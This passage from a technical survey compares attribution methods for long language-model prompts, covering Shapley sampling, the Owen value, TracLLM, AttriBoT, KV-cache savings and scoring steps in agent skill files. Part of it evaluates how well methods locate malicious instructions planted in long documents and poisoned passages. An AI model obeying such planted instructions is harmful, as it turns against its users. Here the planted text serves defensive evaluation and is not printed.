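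Trinh and colleagues created the second situation deliberately. They fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity documents, then gave them 1,987 questions, each with three passages from those documents and three from documents left out of the fine-tuning. For each of four attribution methods, they compared the passage rankings before and after fine-tuning, using an overlap measure that gives most weight to the top of the list. The overlap was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. They also tried to use the scores to identify which passages the models had learned from, but were right at most 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

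Their conclusion that the methods are unfaithful seems too harsh if faithfulness means predicting what happens when a passage is removed, since a passage's score should fall once the model no longer needs it. But their results do show that a user can't tell from a low score whether a passage is irrelevant or just familiar to the model, and a user who discards low-scoring passages may lose the evidence needed to check the answer.

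Researchers can avoid some of the guesswork by planting evidence, as Wang and colleagues did when they hid malicious instructions in long documents. The researcher knows where the planted text is and can confirm that it changed the answer, although such text is often easier to find than ordinary evidence. Researchers can also test on a model whose rules are at least partly known. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) uses these "grey box" models to evaluate methods for detecting interactions.

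### Controlling how much text each method keeps

Some removal tests use the scores themselves as probabilities. In a pair of measures that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, a token with a score of s, between 0 and 1, stays in the prompt with probability s. Otherwise the test replaces its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, with zeros. The first measure, soft sufficiency, is

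max(0, D(all blank) − D(partly blank)) / D(all blank),

where D is the distance between the model's original next-token probabilities and those it gives for the altered prompt. The second measure removes each token with probability s instead and divides the resulting distance by D(all blank).

A method that assigns higher scores keeps more text, which gives it an advantage in soft sufficiency even if it ranks the tokens badly. *Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports the average number of words each method kept on movie reviews classified by Llama. Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of blanking each token, kept 8 words, raw attention weights kept 17, and random scores, which came second out of nine, kept 80.

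To make the comparison fairer, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average becomes a target π:

(1/m) × Σ s(i)^α = π, for m tokens.

For example, scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 keep half the tokens on average, while scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 keep 30%. Squaring the first set gives 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which also keep 30% on average and rank the tokens in the same order as before. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve.

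The table shows soft sufficiency for six of the nine sets of scores on the movie reviews. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, and Saliency uses gradients alone. The columns use different scales, so only the order within a column is meaningful.

| Scores | Words kept before equalising | Raw result | Equalised | Equalised, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
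| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.572 | 0.644 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.557 | 0.582 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.412 | 0.629 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.420 | 0.624 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.526 | 0.649 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.398 | 0.645 |

Equalising the amount of text moved attention from eighth place to third, so its poor raw result was at least partly due to how little text it kept. But random scores stayed second, and on Mistral 7B they had the best average on the second measure. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral relies on many tokens at once, so random removals disrupt it more. They may be right, but it is hard to trust a measure on which random scores beat almost every real method.

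Random scores did fall to last place when Huang and Chan froze the attention weights at their values for the original prompt. That version tests the content of each token, but it no longer predicts how the model behaves on a masked prompt, because the model can't shift its attention to the remaining text as it normally would. Freezing attention also moved Grad-ELLM from first to seventh out of nine, averaged over five datasets on Llama. Even its first place calls for some caution, because Huang and Chan chose the number of model layers it uses by what scored best on these same measures.

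In tests that use only the tokens' ranking by score, again a different method, Value Zeroing, was best on the same movie reviews, both when the test removed the highest-scoring tokens first and when it added them first. Shapley values can be negative or greater than 1, so anyone applying the soft measures to them must first map them to the range from 0 to 1, and different ways of doing so can give different results for the same attribution.

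## Does scoring sentences or documents instead of tokens solve the problem?

The simplest way to make Shapley attribution cheaper is to use larger players. Making players ten times as long cuts the cost of a permutation pass to about a tenth. The table applies this to the 100,000-token prompt priced earlier, at $4 per million tokens, assuming four tokens for every three words, which is typical of English.

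| Players | Tokens per player | Number of players | Tokens read per pass | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 | 100,000 | 5 billion | $20,000 |
| Words | 1.3 | 75,000 | 3.8 billion | $15,000 |
| Sentences | 25 | 4,000 | 200 million | $800 |
| 100-word passages | 133 | 750 | 38 million | $150 |
| Documents | 2,000 | 50 | 2.6 million | $10 |
| Sections | 20,000 | 5 | 0.3 million | $1.20 |

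Five sections form only 32 coalitions, so running the model on all of them gives the exact Shapley values without sampling. This uses 1.6 million tokens and costs $6.40.

The computation required still grows with the square of the prompt length, though, if the players stay the same size. The growth is linear if the number of players stays the same, as when a longer report has the same five sections with more text in each.

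### What a group's score leaves out

If a 15,000-word section gets a high score, the user still doesn't know which sentence or word mattered. A low score can also be misleading, because a section scores zero if one passage makes the answer more likely and another makes it less likely by the same amount.

The scores also depend on where the prompt is divided. In the bridge example, sentences A and B each give the year, and each gets 1/2. Suppose the software instead cuts the prompt after every hundred words, and one cut splits B into two halves that are useless on their own. The value is 1 if A or both halves of B are present, and 0 otherwise. A then gets 2/3 and each half of B gets 1/6, so B's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3 even though the text is the same. Cutting at sentence or paragraph breaks avoids splitting sentences, but someone still has to choose which breaks to use.

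### Small players with fewer coalitions

A user who needs word-level scores can keep tokens as the players and test fewer coalitions. In *TokenSHAP* (2024), Goldshmidt and Horovicz estimate each token's Shapley value by Monte Carlo (random) sampling. They report better faithfulness, consistency and agreement with human judgments than existing methods, and describe the approach as scalable. Naudot and colleagues object that the sampling makes the scores unstable. Sampling also doesn't reduce the number of players, so the minimum number of model calls stays the same.

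*SyntaxShap* (2024) treats words as the players and allows only coalitions that fit the sentence's dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. For models such as Mistral 7B, the paper reports that the resulting explanations are more faithful and coherent than those from standard methods that ignore syntax. Because the method averages over only some coalitions, its scores are not ordinary Shapley values. A dependency tree describes a single sentence, so there is no obvious way to use it to choose coalitions across a long document.

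*llmSHAP*, by Naudot and colleagues, can instead limit coalitions by position, sliding a window of w neighbouring players along the prompt one player at a time. At each position, it keeps everything outside the window in the prompt and computes exact Shapley values for the players inside. A player's final score is the average of its values across the windows that contain it. For n players this takes at most (n − w + 1) × 2^w calls, which grows linearly with n when w is fixed. A window of one player gives leave-one-out scores, and a window covering the whole prompt gives Shapley values.

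The method never removes text outside the window. If sentences A and B give the same year but are further apart than the window is wide, one is always present when the method removes the other, so both score zero, just as in leave-one-out. Interchangeable sentences can also get different scores when they are next to each other. Suppose A and B are the first two sentences of a longer prompt and the window holds three sentences. A is in only one window, where it scores 1/2. B also scores 1/2 in that window, but it scores 0 in the next, where A is always present, so its average is 1/4. The two scores add up to 3/4 instead of 1.

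The method is also expensive on long prompts, because every call contains nearly all the text. For 4,000 sentences and a window of three, it requires 15,996 different masked prompts of about 100,000 tokens each. Running them with Claude Opus 5.5 would cost $6,400, as much as eight permutation passes.

Naudot and colleagues also worked out which axioms each method satisfies when the model's answers are partly random:

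| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new answer for every term | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley, stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

(The scores printed in their four-player counterexample for the sliding window don't follow from their own algorithm, which gives 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2. Those scores break both axioms as well, so the conclusion stands.)

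The "yes" entries in the first row are conditional, because symmetry and the null-player axiom hold only if the measured values happen to match exactly. When the model's answers are random, a sentence that has no effect on the model will still appear to change the value slightly, so it will get a small score. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires an exact match, and they don't claim that a match is likely.

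In the tests, which used 4 to 10 symptoms, a window of three agreed with the full Shapley calculation more consistently than leave-one-out did, but less consistently than the version with stored answers. A window of three covers much of a list that short, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a document with thousands of sentences.

### Scoring passages first, then sentences and words

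Coarse-to-fine attribution uses large players to find the important regions of a prompt and small players only within them:

1. Split the prompt into passages and estimate a score for each.
2. Keep the few passages with the highest scores.
3. Split those passages into sentences and score the sentences.
4. Keep the best sentences and score their words.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, which scores larger units of text before moving to smaller ones. MExGen works with different attribution algorithms, and the paper concentrates on those whose number of model calls grows linearly with the number of players. The paper tests MExGen on summaries and on questions about a supplied text, using automatic measures and human judges, and reports more faithful explanations of the model's output. TextGenSHAP and AttriBoT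 also move from larger units to smaller ones, and the AttriBoT paper tests whether sentence scores add up to paragraph scores.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies MExGen to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The program scores every sentence, keeps only the top one and then scores the words inside it. At both levels it uses L-SHAP, a variant of the Shapley value that considers only coalitions of nearby players. Keeping one sentence is reasonable for SQuAD, where a single sentence usually contains the answer, but a poor choice for a question that needs information from two.

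In the 100,000-token prompt, nearly all the cost comes from the first stage, where one pass over the 750 passages costs $150. If the method then keeps five passages and deletes the rest, about 27 sentences remain, and a pass over them costs about four cents.

Deleting the rest is also the main risk. Suppose a user asks whether a bridge opened before a tunnel. Passage 1 gives the bridge's opening year and passage 2 gives the tunnel's. Together they raise the answer's log-probability by 6, but neither changes it alone. Passage 3 contains wording that the answer repeats, which adds 4. Passage 4 is irrelevant. The Shapley values are 3, 3, 4 and 0.

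A method that keeps two passages will keep passage 3 and must break a tie for the other. If it keeps passage 1, it drops passage 2, and every sentence of passage 1 then scores zero in the next stage because the bridge's year is useless without the tunnel's. Only passage 3, which accounts for 4 of the total of 10, gets credit in the final explanation, and both facts that the answer depends on are left out.

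Leaving the discarded passages in the prompt as fixed text would avoid those zeros but create other errors. With passage 2 always present, the scores for the sentences of passage 1 would sum to 6, although the passage itself scored only 3. Any sentence whose content also appears in a discarded passage would score zero. Every call in the second stage would also have to process nearly the whole prompt.

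### The Owen value

The *Owen value*, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, scores players inside groups consistently. It works like the Shapley value but uses only orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another, with no outsiders between them. Shuffling the groups, then shuffling the members within each group, produces a random order of this kind.

Suppose there are m groups, and player i belongs to a group with b members. Write w(s, n) = s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!, the usual Shapley weight for a coalition of s players out of n. The Owen value is

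Ow(i) = Σ over H Σ over T of w(|H|, m) × w(|T|, b) × [ v(H and T, with i) − v(H and T) ].

Here H runs over all sets of groups other than i's, with each group in H included in full, and T runs over all sets of the other members of i's group.

If sentences A, B and D all give the same year, their Shapley values are 1/3 each. If A and B are in one paragraph and D is in another, the Owen value first divides the credit equally between the paragraphs and then within them, so A and B get 1/4 each and D gets 1/2. The scores inside a group always add up to the group's Shapley value. But D has twice A's score even though the two sentences are interchangeable, so symmetry holds only within a group and between whole groups. Whether that is fair depends on whether the paragraph break is meaningful.

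The Owen value needs far fewer coalitions than the Shapley value, because it uses only those in which at most one group is partly present. For 20 paragraphs in five sections of four, that means 1,152 coalitions instead of 1,048,576.

It also suits coarse-to-fine attribution. Suppose a user has already run permutation passes over 750 passages and stored the results. To score the sentences of one passage, the user starts from the text that came before it in each stored order and adds its sentences one at a time. The values before and after the whole passage are already known, so a passage of five sentences takes only four new calls per order. Refining five such passages takes 20 extra calls per order, or about $4 on top of $150. Because the other passages are still added whole, the scores for the sentences of passage 1 in the bridge-and-tunnel example would add up to 3, the score for the passage.

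Eyal Winter extended the same idea in 1989 to more than two levels, such as documents, sections and sentences. His value keeps each block together at every level.

### TracLLM: searching over groups of passages

The first stage of coarse-to-fine attribution still takes a lot of computation if it has to score hundreds of passages. In TracLLM, Wang and colleagues start with much larger groups of passages and repeatedly halve them. The user chooses K, the number of passages to find (5 by default).

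An average NarrativeQA document has about 185 passages of 100 words. The search repeatedly splits the document in half until it has more than K groups. With K = 5, this gives eight groups of about 23 passages. The search estimates a score for each group by permutation sampling, keeps the best five and splits each of them in half, which gives ten groups of about 12 passages. It repeats the scoring and splitting until the five groups it keeps are single passages, which takes about six rounds.

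For each permutation, the search makes about 64 calls, compared with 186 for ordinary sampling. Its calls also get shorter as it discards text, so together they process the equivalent of about 11 full documents, compared with 93. In general, the number of calls grows with K × log n instead of n, and the number of tokens grows in proportion to the prompt's length instead of its square. By the same count, each permutation of the 100,000-token prompt costs $4.50, down from $150.

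The table shows how well each method found the planted instructions in the NarrativeQA documents. Precision is the fraction of the five returned passages that contained part of an instruction, and recall is the fraction of all such passages that the method found. Even a perfect method usually couldn't reach full recall, because passage boundaries often split an instruction in two, leaving more than five passages to find.

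| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 0.95 | 0.83 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.21 | 0.18 | 464 |
| ContextCite, 500 masked prompts | 0.78 | 0.69 | 648 |
| Shapley, 5 permutations | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1,043 |
| Shapley, 20 permutations | 0.93 | 0.82 | 4,280 |
| TracLLM | 0.96 | 0.84 | 645 |

TracLLM was 6.6 times as fast as Shapley sampling with 20 permutations, or 7 times by the figures in the paper's text (652 against 4,564 seconds), and slightly more accurate. It was about 4.7 times as fast on the shorter MuSiQue and QMSum documents, with almost identical accuracy, and about twice as fast with only 50 retrieved texts as players. At 40,000 words it was 18 times as fast, though that figure comes from a single synthetic document. Based on token counts, the expected speedups are about 8 times for NarrativeQA, 5 for MuSiQue and 18 for the synthetic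 document, so the savings are what the design should produce.

The method in the first row of the table scores each passage alone, by giving the model one passage at a time and measuring the probability of the response. Together these calls process the document's text only once, and the method was nearly as accurate as TracLLM in less than 1% of the time. It worked because each copy of the instruction could change the answer by itself. With only one copy in each document, its average recall over the three datasets was 0.84, compared with 0.93 for TracLLM. When two planted texts worked only as a pair, it recovered 14% of them and TracLLM recovered 95%. Wang and colleagues didn't run ordinary Shapley sampling on those pairs.

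TracLLM's final scores can rank passages, but they aren't Shapley values and don't divide the effect among the passages. For each group, the method averages only the largest 20% of the marginal contributions, or four out of 20 permutations. Wang and colleagues argue that a passage useful only in combination adds nothing in many orders, and that these zeros dilute its score. On one set of poisoned documents, averaging only the largest contributions raised precision from 0.78 to 0.90. In the bridge example, though, A and B would each get about 1, for a total of 2. The method then takes the largest of three scores for each passage: this average, twice the leave-one-out score, and the score of the passage alone.

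Wang and colleagues also prove that the search can't miss a relevant passage if the answer depends on a fixed set of at most K passages, either needing all of them or appearing whenever any one is present. The proof assumes exact Shapley values and counts a coalition as 1 if the model gives the same answer and 0 otherwise. A group then scores above zero if it contains a relevant passage, and zero otherwise. At most K groups can contain relevant passages, so all of those groups survive each round. The proof doesn't cover the bridge-and-tunnel example, where three passages matter and the method keeps two.

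If K is too small, the user can delete the passages the search found, check whether the model still gives the same answer, and search again if it does. With ten planted instructions and K = 5, this took 2.11 searches on average and reached a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.80.

### Reports with a handful of sections

Some texts have few enough parts that their Shapley values can be computed exactly. *Shapley in Context* uses the headings in companies' risk disclosures as the players. GPT-5.2 rates the company's risk from 0 to 10 based on the sections in each coalition, and that rating is the coalition's value. Silicon Valley Bank's disclosure for 2022 has six headings over about 20 pages, so exact values need 64 ratings, which took about ten seconds. Chen and Guo averaged the scores over 30 runs.

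| Heading | Score |
|---|---|
| Credit risks | 4.04 |
| Market and liquidity risks | 2.75 |
| Operational risks | 1.02 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory risks | 1.01 |
| Strategic, reputational and other risks | 0.96 |
| General risk factors | 0.22 |

The scores add up to the overall rating of 10, and their 95% confidence intervals extend no more than about 0.1 on either side. Chen and Guo see the result as a success because the bank collapsed in March 2023. The scores may describe the model's rating correctly, but they are weak evidence that the model identified what was wrong with the bank. The highest score went to credit risks, while Chen and Guo attribute the collapse mainly to rising interest rates and a rush of withdrawals, which belong under market and liquidity risks. GPT-5.2's training data also almost certainly included news of the collapse.

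### Steps in an agent's skill file

An agent skill is a file of instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as editing spreadsheets. Here the players are the steps in the file, and the value is how often the agent succeeds. Each evaluation requires the agent to carry out whole tasks, which takes more than a single model call.

In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed exact Shapley values for skills with 9, 10 and 11 steps. That took 512, 1,024 and 2,048 versions of the files, each tested on three tasks, for a total of 10,752 agent runs. When they removed steps in order of score, success fell fastest with the Shapley ranking. However, this test probably favoured Shapley values, because it averaged success over all versions without the removed steps, using the same measurements that had produced the scores.

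Liu and colleagues also propose an estimator that needs fewer evaluations. It stores every result and looks for pairs of versions that differ by one step, since each pair gives a marginal contribution. It then chooses new versions that form many such pairs, especially where earlier contributions varied most. For a ten-step skill, 99 versions gave 206 marginal contributions this way, compared with 115 distinct ones from permutation sampling. The estimator had a lower error than four alternatives when few versions were tested, but Liu and colleagues describe it as biased because it deliberately samples some kinds of coalition more than others. They also warn that in a tightly linked procedure, removing any middle step can break everything after it. A step's high score may then mean only that other steps depend on it.

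*What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) deals with this problem by ruling out broken files. A step can enter only after the steps, definitions or scripts it needs, and steps in the same section must enter together, as in Winter's value. The scores are averages over only the permitted orders, so they differ from ordinary Shapley values. Li and colleagues also compute each score twice, once deleting the missing steps and once replacing them with neutral text of the same length. The difference between the two scores estimates how much a step hurts merely by taking up space.

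The skills in Li and colleagues' study have between 16 and 49 units. For a 50-unit skill, a full calculation with ten orders and 40 test tasks would take 40,800 agent runs. Li and colleagues reduce this to about 1,900 by testing each order on only eight tasks and stopping once the score is close to that of the full skill. They use the same eight tasks for every comparison within an order, so differences in task difficulty largely cancel out.

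In artificial skills with planted pairs of steps, the method gave sensible scores to duplicates and to steps that worked only together, whereas leave-one-out gave the duplicates zero. On real skills, the scores added up to between 0.95 and 1.04 times the measured improvement. A close match is expected, because the changes along any order add up to the total by construction, apart from what early stopping leaves out.

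A more useful test was whether the scores could help an editor shorten a skill. An editor given the scores cut four skills to 69% of their original length on average, and the success rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. Li and colleagues call the compression lossless, but the confidence interval for one skill ran from a loss of 14.5 points to a gain of 4.8.

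## How much computation can masked prompts share?

Most masked prompts repeat text that the model processed in an earlier call. Software can store some of the model's intermediate results and reuse them, but only up to the point where two prompts first differ. The saving therefore depends on how an estimator chooses its coalitions and where the players appear in the prompt.

### What a KV cache stores

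In each layer, a language model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The attention step compares the current token with the keys of the earlier tokens to calculate a weight for each one, then uses these weights to mix their values into the current token's representation. A *KV cache* keeps the keys and values in memory so that later calls can reuse them.

Attention in these models is causal, meaning each token receives information only from the tokens before it. If two prompts open with the same 5,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are the same in both. After the first difference, the keys and values differ even where the wording is identical, because each token's representation depends on all the tokens before it. If a masked prompt leaves out sentence 40 of 100, the model can reuse the keys and values for sentences 1 to 39 but must process sentences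 41 to 100 again.

This kind of reuse is common. *CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that use it, and reports that turning it off can make the wait for the first token up to 14 times as long for a 10,000-token prompt to Mistral 7B. The reuse doesn't change the model's output, apart from small rounding differences. It differs from the response cache in llmSHAP, which saves a call only when the same coalition comes up again.

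The main cost is memory. At 16-bit precision, Llama 3.1 8B needs about 131 kilobytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for a 100,000-token prompt.

### The saving for each sampling scheme

The table shows how many sentences a model must process for a prompt of 200 equally long sentences, if masking deletes text. The counts are derived rather than measured, and they exclude the question and the response.

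| Scheme | Without a cache | With a cache | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 39,800 | 19,900 | 50% |
| One permutation pass | 20,100 | 10,150 | 49.5% |
| 1,000 KernelSHAP masks | 100,000 | about 83,000 | 17% |
| 1,000 uniform random masks | 100,000 | about 95,600 | 4.4% |

For leave-one-out, the model has usually processed the full prompt while writing its response. Removing player i then requires reprocessing only the n − i players after it. Over all n players, the total is n(n − 1)/2, half of the n(n − 1) needed without a cache.

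In a permutation pass, each coalition contains one more player than the last. When the coalition reaches k players, the new one is equally likely to be in any of the k places in the text, and the model must process it and everything after it. That is (k + 1)/2 players on average, so a whole pass takes

Σ over k from 1 to n of (k + 1)/2 = n(n + 3)/4 players,

compared with n(n + 1)/2 without a cache. The three-sentence bridge prompt is small enough to check by hand. Adding the sentences in the order A, B, C means processing 3 sentences, because each new one goes at the end. The order C, B, A takes 6, because each new sentence goes at the start and nothing is reusable. The average over all six orders is 4.5, as the formula predicts, compared with 6 without a cache. The saving is only a quarter for three sentences but approaches half as n grows.

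Uniform random masks share much less. Two of them match on the first j players with probability 1/2^j. Among m masks, the longest initial run of players on which a given mask matches another tends to be about log2(m). For 1,000 masks, that is about 10 players out of 200, or 5%.

An exact count gives a slightly lower figure. The expected number of different ways in which m masks treat the first j players is

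D(j) = 2^j × (1 − (1 − 1/2^j)^m),

and the model has to process each of these openings only once. The average number of shared positions per mask is therefore the sum of 1 − D(j)/m over all j. For m = 1,000 this comes to 8.9 positions, or 4.4% of 200. With 4,000 sentences the saving falls to 0.2%, because the masks still share only about nine positions.

KernelSHAP does better because many of the coalitions it samples are nearly complete prompts. If a coalition is missing r players, the text before the first gap makes up 1/(r + 1) of it on average. Averaging over the coalition sizes that KernelSHAP samples gives a saving of about

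1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is 17% for 200 sentences and 11% for 4,000. This counts only text shared with the full prompt, so the true saving is a little higher.

Random masks can be designed to share more computation. For example, one could draw 100 random masks for the first half of the prompt and combine each with ten random masks for the second half. The model would process about 55,000 sentences for these 1,000 masks instead of 100,000. But the sentences in the first half would appear in only 100 different combinations instead of 1,000, so their scores would be noisier.

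### What the saving is worth on a long prompt

At best, caching halves the bill for a permutation pass. If reused text were free, one pass over the 4,000 sentences of the 100,000-token prompt would cost about $400 instead of $800 with Claude Opus 5.5, and 100 passes would cost $40,000. Providers discount reused text but still charge for it, so the actual cost of a pass is between $400 and $800. Caching doesn't reduce the number of calls, and the cost still grows with the square of the prompt length.

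On very long prompts, caching saves less than half of the computation. The model must compare each reprocessed token with all the tokens before it, including the cached ones, so caching removes only about a third of the attention comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B at 100,000 tokens, where attention takes more computation than the rest of the model, the total saving is about 40%.

Caching also makes the calls harder to run in parallel. Each coalition in a permutation pass reuses the cache from the one before it, so the calls within a pass have to run in order, although separate passes can run in parallel. Leave-one-out calls can all run in parallel because each starts from the cache of the full prompt.

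The position of the players can matter far more than the sampling scheme. Suppose a prompt consists of 90,000 tokens of fixed text and 400 sentences to score, totalling 10,000 tokens. Without a cache, the model processes about 38 million tokens in one permutation pass. With a cache, it processes the fixed text only once if that text comes first, which reduces the total to about 1.1 million tokens, a saving of 97%. If the fixed text comes last, the model has to process it again in nearly every call, and the saving is about 3%. Moving the fixed text to the front would reduce the computation, but the scores would then describe the reordered prompt, and models can respond differently to the same text in a different order.

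*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* describes ShaQ, a method that has this favourable layout by design. Its players are ambiguous phrases in a user's question, and a coalition adds statements that clarify some of those phrases. A coalition's value is how much its clarifications reduce the uncertainty of the model's answer. Every prompt starts with the same question and only the clarifications after it change, so the model can reuse its computation for the whole question. The paper argues for this saving from the design but doesn't measure it.

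ShaQ also shares answers between coalitions. In the paper's experiments, another model writes three possible clarifications for each ambiguous phrase, and the program collects five answers for every combination that clarifies all the phrases. Two phrases give nine combinations and 45 answers. To find the value of a smaller coalition, the program averages the answer probabilities over the clarifications that the coalition leaves open, without making further calls. This is practical only for a few phrases, because n phrases have 3^n combinations. It also doesn't help when masking deletes text, because averaging answers to complete prompts cannot show what the model would do with a sentence missing.

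### AttriBoT: faster leave-one-out scores for large models

AttriBoT adds three approximations to the cache. It estimates the leave-one-out score, not the Shapley value, for models with about 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, and also on Qwen 2.5 72B. The prompts were questions about supplied text, and the players were the text's sentences or paragraphs, averaging between 38 and 50 per prompt.

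To judge an approximation, they computed exact leave-one-out scores with the large model and used a statistical test to pick out the sentences with unusually high scores. They then measured how highly the approximation ranked those sentences, using mean average precision, which is 1 if all of them come first. This measure ignores the order of the unimportant sentences, which is reasonable if most of the text has almost no effect on the answer.

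The cache made leave-one-out scoring about 1.6 times as fast in practice, compared with 2 times in theory. The theoretical figure excludes the question and the response. In the prompts that Liu and colleagues used, the question comes after the supplied text, so the model has to process both again in every call. That probably explains part of the gap, and GPUs also tend to process short pieces of text less efficiently.

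**Scoring paragraphs first.** AttriBoT's coarse-to-fine method computes leave-one-out scores for paragraphs, deletes all but the highest-scoring few, and then computes leave-one-out scores for the remaining sentences. For a prompt with ten paragraphs of four sentences each, keeping two paragraphs takes 3.75 times fewer operations than scoring all 40 sentences. As prompts get longer, the speed-up approaches the number of sentences per paragraph if the number of paragraphs kept stays the same.

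The method assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between the two was high on HotpotQA (0.97), but the bridge example shows how the assumption can fail. If sentences A and B give the same year in one paragraph, removing the paragraph has a large effect, while removing either sentence alone has none. If they are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs score zero and the method may delete them. If it deletes only one, the sentence in the remaining paragraph gets full credit, although its exact leave-one-out score is zero. Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates from the prompt before attribution, which is sensible for exact copies but harder to do when two sentences state the same fact in different words.

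After the large model writes a response, a smaller *proxy model* from the same family can measure how the response's probability changes when text is missing from the prompt. The proxy doesn't need to be able to write the response itself. Computation is roughly proportional to model size, so an 8-billion-parameter proxy for a 70-billion-parameter model needs about a ninth of the computation. On HotpotQA, sentence scores from the 8B model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from Llama 70B. A 1B model needs about a seventieth of the computation, and its scores still had a correlation of 0.88.

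These results make it more plausible that a user could explain an expensive model with a cheaper one, but they don't show that this works for every pair of models. When Liu and colleagues used Mistral 7B or Qwen 7B as the proxy for Llama 70B, the results were somewhat worse than with a smaller Llama. A user of a closed model often doesn't know whether the cheaper version was trained on the same data.

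**Using a smaller model to choose what the large one scores.** AttriBoT can also delete the sentences that the proxy ranks lowest and have the large model score the rest. The ten sentences that Llama 8B ranked highest included 85% of those that Llama 70B scored unusually high. The large model can correct the proxy's errors among the sentences that remain, but it can't recover the 15% that were deleted.

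Combining the techniques made attribution more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out and about 30 times as fast as generating the response. At those ratios, attributing a HotpotQA answer that took 18 GPU-seconds to generate would take 0.6 GPU-seconds, compared with about 180 for exact leave-one-out.

Liu and colleagues report only a 10% drop in mean average precision at that speed, but that figure measures agreement with sentences that people marked as evidence. AttriBoT is supposed to approximate the large model's own leave-one-out scores. Liu and colleagues also found that the fast versions stayed closer to the human labels than to those scores, so the loss of accuracy in approximating the scores was greater than 10%.

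AttriBoT recovered leave-one-out scores as well as ContextCite did, with several orders of magnitude less computation. The comparison favours AttriBoT, since ContextCite isn't designed to estimate those scores. The test prompts were also short, with an average length between 1,249 and 4,116 tokens, partly because exact scores for longer ones would have been impractical to compute. The same correlations may not hold for a 100,000-token prompt.

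### Which of these techniques work for Shapley values?

The cache works for permutation sampling almost as well as for leave-one-out, and it introduces no new error. The other techniques need more care.

A proxy model can run the same permutations as the large model, and its Shapley values might be close. But AttriBoT measured its correlations on prompts with one sentence missing, while Shapley values also depend on prompts with most of the text missing. A 70-billion-parameter model may have learned a fact in training that a 1-billion-parameter model can only get from the prompt. In that case, both models answer correctly when the text is nearly complete, but only the large one does when the text is gone, so the small model's scores would exaggerate how much the large one relied on the text.

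The user can limit this error by doing most of the sampling on the proxy and using the large model to correct the scores. This means running many permutations on the proxy and a few on both models, then adding the average difference (large model minus proxy) to the proxy's scores. The corrected scores are right on average for the large model, however different the proxy is. The amount of computation saved depends on how closely the models agree. If their marginal contributions varied equally and had a correlation of 0.94, the differences would have only 12% of the variance of the large model's own contributions, so the correction would need about an eighth as many permutations on the large model. AttriBoT doesn't test this, and the correlation across a full range of coalitions could well be lower.

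Deleting low-scoring paragraphs is riskier, as the bridge-and-tunnel example showed. With the Owen value, a user can also score paragraphs first, but without deleting any.

### TextGenSHAP: an early attempt at long documents

TextGenSHAP, from 2023, uses that approach, first scoring whole documents and then splitting only those whose scores exceed a threshold. Enouen and colleagues split documents into sentences and sentences into words, using thresholds of 10% and 30%.

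TextGenSHAP's value function comes from voting theory. In 1954, Shapley and Martin Shubik adapted the Shapley value to measure how much power each voter has in a committee. In TextGenSHAP, the tokens are the voters and the model's answer is the winner of the election. If adding a token changes the answer from "1923" to "1932", the token gets one vote for "1932". Dividing a token's votes by the number of permutations gives it a separate score for each answer that appeared, including wrong ones. The method doesn't subtract a vote when an answer disappears, so an answer that disappears and returns during a pass gets votes twice, and its scores can add up to more than 1.

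Generating a new answer for every masked prompt is slow, but many masked prompts lead to the same few answers. TextGenSHAP stores the answers already generated in a tree, where answers that begin with the same words share a branch. For each new masked prompt, it runs the decoder, the part of the model that generates the answer, once over the whole tree. Each token attends only to the tokens before it on its own branch. If the model's most likely token at every step follows a branch to its end, that branch is the answer. Otherwise, the model generates the answer one token at a time, and the program adds it to the tree.

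This is a form of *speculative decoding*, in which software guesses the output and the model checks the guess in one step, without changing the answer. For a five-token answer, a correct guess replaces five steps with one, but the model still has to read the masked prompt. The technique doesn't help when the response is fixed, because the model then generates no new text.

Enouen and colleagues found that ordinary token-level permutation sampling took 12 to 20 hours per question with 100 permutations over ten documents on one A100 GPU. The hierarchy and the answer tree cut this to about an hour. With 10 permutations on the larger of the two models, the time fell from about two hours to five minutes. Some of the speed-up comes from calculating less, because the hierarchy scores individual tokens only in the documents that pass the threshold.

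TextGenSHAP saved much more computation with a third model, fusion-in-decoder. Its encoder reads each passage separately, and its decoder uses all the encoded passages to write an answer. Since no passage affects the encoding of another, TextGenSHAP encodes each one once and then hides different passages from the decoder. Only the decoder reruns for each coalition, and in these tests it handled up to 100 coalitions at a time. Computing document scores took less than ten seconds, down from several minutes.

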